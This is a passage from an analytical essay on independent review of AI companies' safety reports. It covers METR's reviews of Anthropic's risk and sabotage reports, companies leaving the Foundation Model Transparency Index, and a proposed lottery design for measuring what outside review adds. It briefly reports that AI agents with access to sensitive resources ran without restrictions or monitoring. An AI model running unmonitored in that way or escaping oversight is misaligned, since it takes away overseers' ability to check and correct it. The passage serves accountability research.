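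METR has also used a format that makes a reviewer's influence easier to see. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, METR published both its recommendations on the company's safety experiments and what the company did in response. Readers of an ordinary system card can't tell which tests a developer added or repeated because an outsider asked.

### What a ranking achieved, and how companies left it

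The Foundation Model Transparency Index puts pressure on companies to disclose information but doesn't verify what they say. This seemed to work well in 2024. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They argued that the index had probably contributed to the improvement.

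Wan and colleagues have a good case, because companies first published these facts in reports they wrote for the index. Companies might eventually have released some of the facts elsewhere, but the reports would not have existed without the index. Wan and colleagues add that every company scored in both 2023 and 2024 published new information, and that some set up internal procedures for answering the index team. New information accounted for about half the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

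The average covers only the 14 companies that agreed to submit reports, out of the 19 the team approached. If the other five disclosed nothing new, the average across all 19 was about 12 indicators.

Much of the new information was also easy to give. Several companies, for example, said that they did not use human labour to create training data. Others clarified their rules for users, or revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used. Companies still disclosed little about copyright, access to data and their models' effects on society. These findings include no evidence that companies published unfavourable results from tests of dangerous abilities.

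A year later, the share of approached companies that participated fell from 74 to 30 percent, and scores also fell, for several reasons. The team could still rank companies that declined, but only on public information. A company that left lost some points but kept its unpublished information private, and several evidently thought that worthwhile. Even companies that stayed could stop disclosing information they had previously shared, as AI21 Labs did with its figures on computing, energy and emissions.

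A company can leave METR's reviews as easily as it can leave the index. Anthropic invited METR to review its report, and nothing obliges it to do so for the next one. A company may be happy to have a report reviewed when it finds low risk, but would have more to lose if its models had become much more dangerous. Past cooperation makes stopping harder, because readers would notice the missing review and wonder about it. However, readers also noticed when companies left the index, and those companies still did not return.

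### Can a review make a thin report look better?

Critics of voluntary review can cite the May case, in which Anthropic based a conclusion about catastrophic risk largely on a poorly designed survey and METR, a respected outside body, publicly agreed with the conclusion. People who heard only that METR agreed would think better of the report than METR did. A company could therefore publish weak evidence and gain credibility from a reviewer who had stronger evidence from elsewhere. It would then have less reason to collect better evidence itself.

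METR accepted that the risk was low in all five reviews, which adds to the worry. An honest reviewer would do that if the risk was low each time, but so would a lenient one, so readers can't tell from these results which kind METR is. According to Scripps News, METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations. But it depends on companies for access, and they give it free use of their models for its evaluations and research.

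But METR said plainly, in the opening summary of its May review, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A lenient reviewer would have had little reason to do that, or to suggest in November, shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, that the company's models might have crossed a threshold. Without METR, readers would have had the same thin report and the same confident sentence about the survey, with no warning about either. McCandlish also admitted, in reply to METR's report, that the redactions made checking harder.

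The reply is convincing for people who read the reviews, but less so for customers and legislators, who are more likely to see a headline or a line in a system card. METR rates the evidence and the conclusion separately, which would help these readers if the short versions included both ratings. Any system card would have room for a sentence such as "METR agrees that the risk is low, but not on the evidence in this report."

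### Why nobody has measured the effect

None of this shows how much more informative outside review would make the average report. To measure that, a researcher would need to know what developers would have written without a reviewer, and no one has a record of that.

The two drafts of the sabotage report come closest to showing whether outside review helped. If METR raised no new objections to the second draft, Anthropic's revision removed 8 of METR's 23 objections, or about a third. But METR counted its own objections, and Anthropic was also getting comments from internal reviewers, who might have prompted some of the same changes. The comparison could also understate the benefit of outside review, because Anthropic knew METR would read the first draft and may have written it more carefully as a result.

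Comparing reviewed companies with others doesn't work either, because there are too few developers and they choose whether to invite reviewers. Other influences also changed at the same time. California's law took effect in January 2026, weeks before the two reports on Opus 4.6. That February, Anthropic promised regular risk reports in its new safety policy. By November it was also preparing to sell shares, which brings its own disclosure duties.

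The August report shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In it, Anthropic lists changes to its policies on redactions and on the review of risk reports, both subjects that had come up in METR's work. Anthropic also volunteered some embarrassing facts. One, highlighted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. METR's earlier reviews may have encouraged this candour, but so may the new laws, the incidents of that summer or the views of the people who wrote the report.

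The Gujarat researchers solved this problem by assigning auditors by lottery, and a developer could do something similar within a single report. The developer would deposit a dated copy of the draft before any outsider saw it. A lottery would then send half of the sections to an outside reviewer, while the developer's own staff reviewed all of them as usual. Scorers who didn't know which sections the outsider had read would score the deposited and published versions against a content standard.

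Suppose the sections sent to the outside reviewer rose from 10 points out of 20 to 15, and the rest rose from 10 to 12. The outside comments would then have added about 3 points, because internal editing and new legal duties would have affected both halves. This estimate would be too low if authors also used the comments to improve the other sections. It would also exclude the extra care authors take when they expect a review, unless the developer told only some of them in advance that their section was in the lottery.
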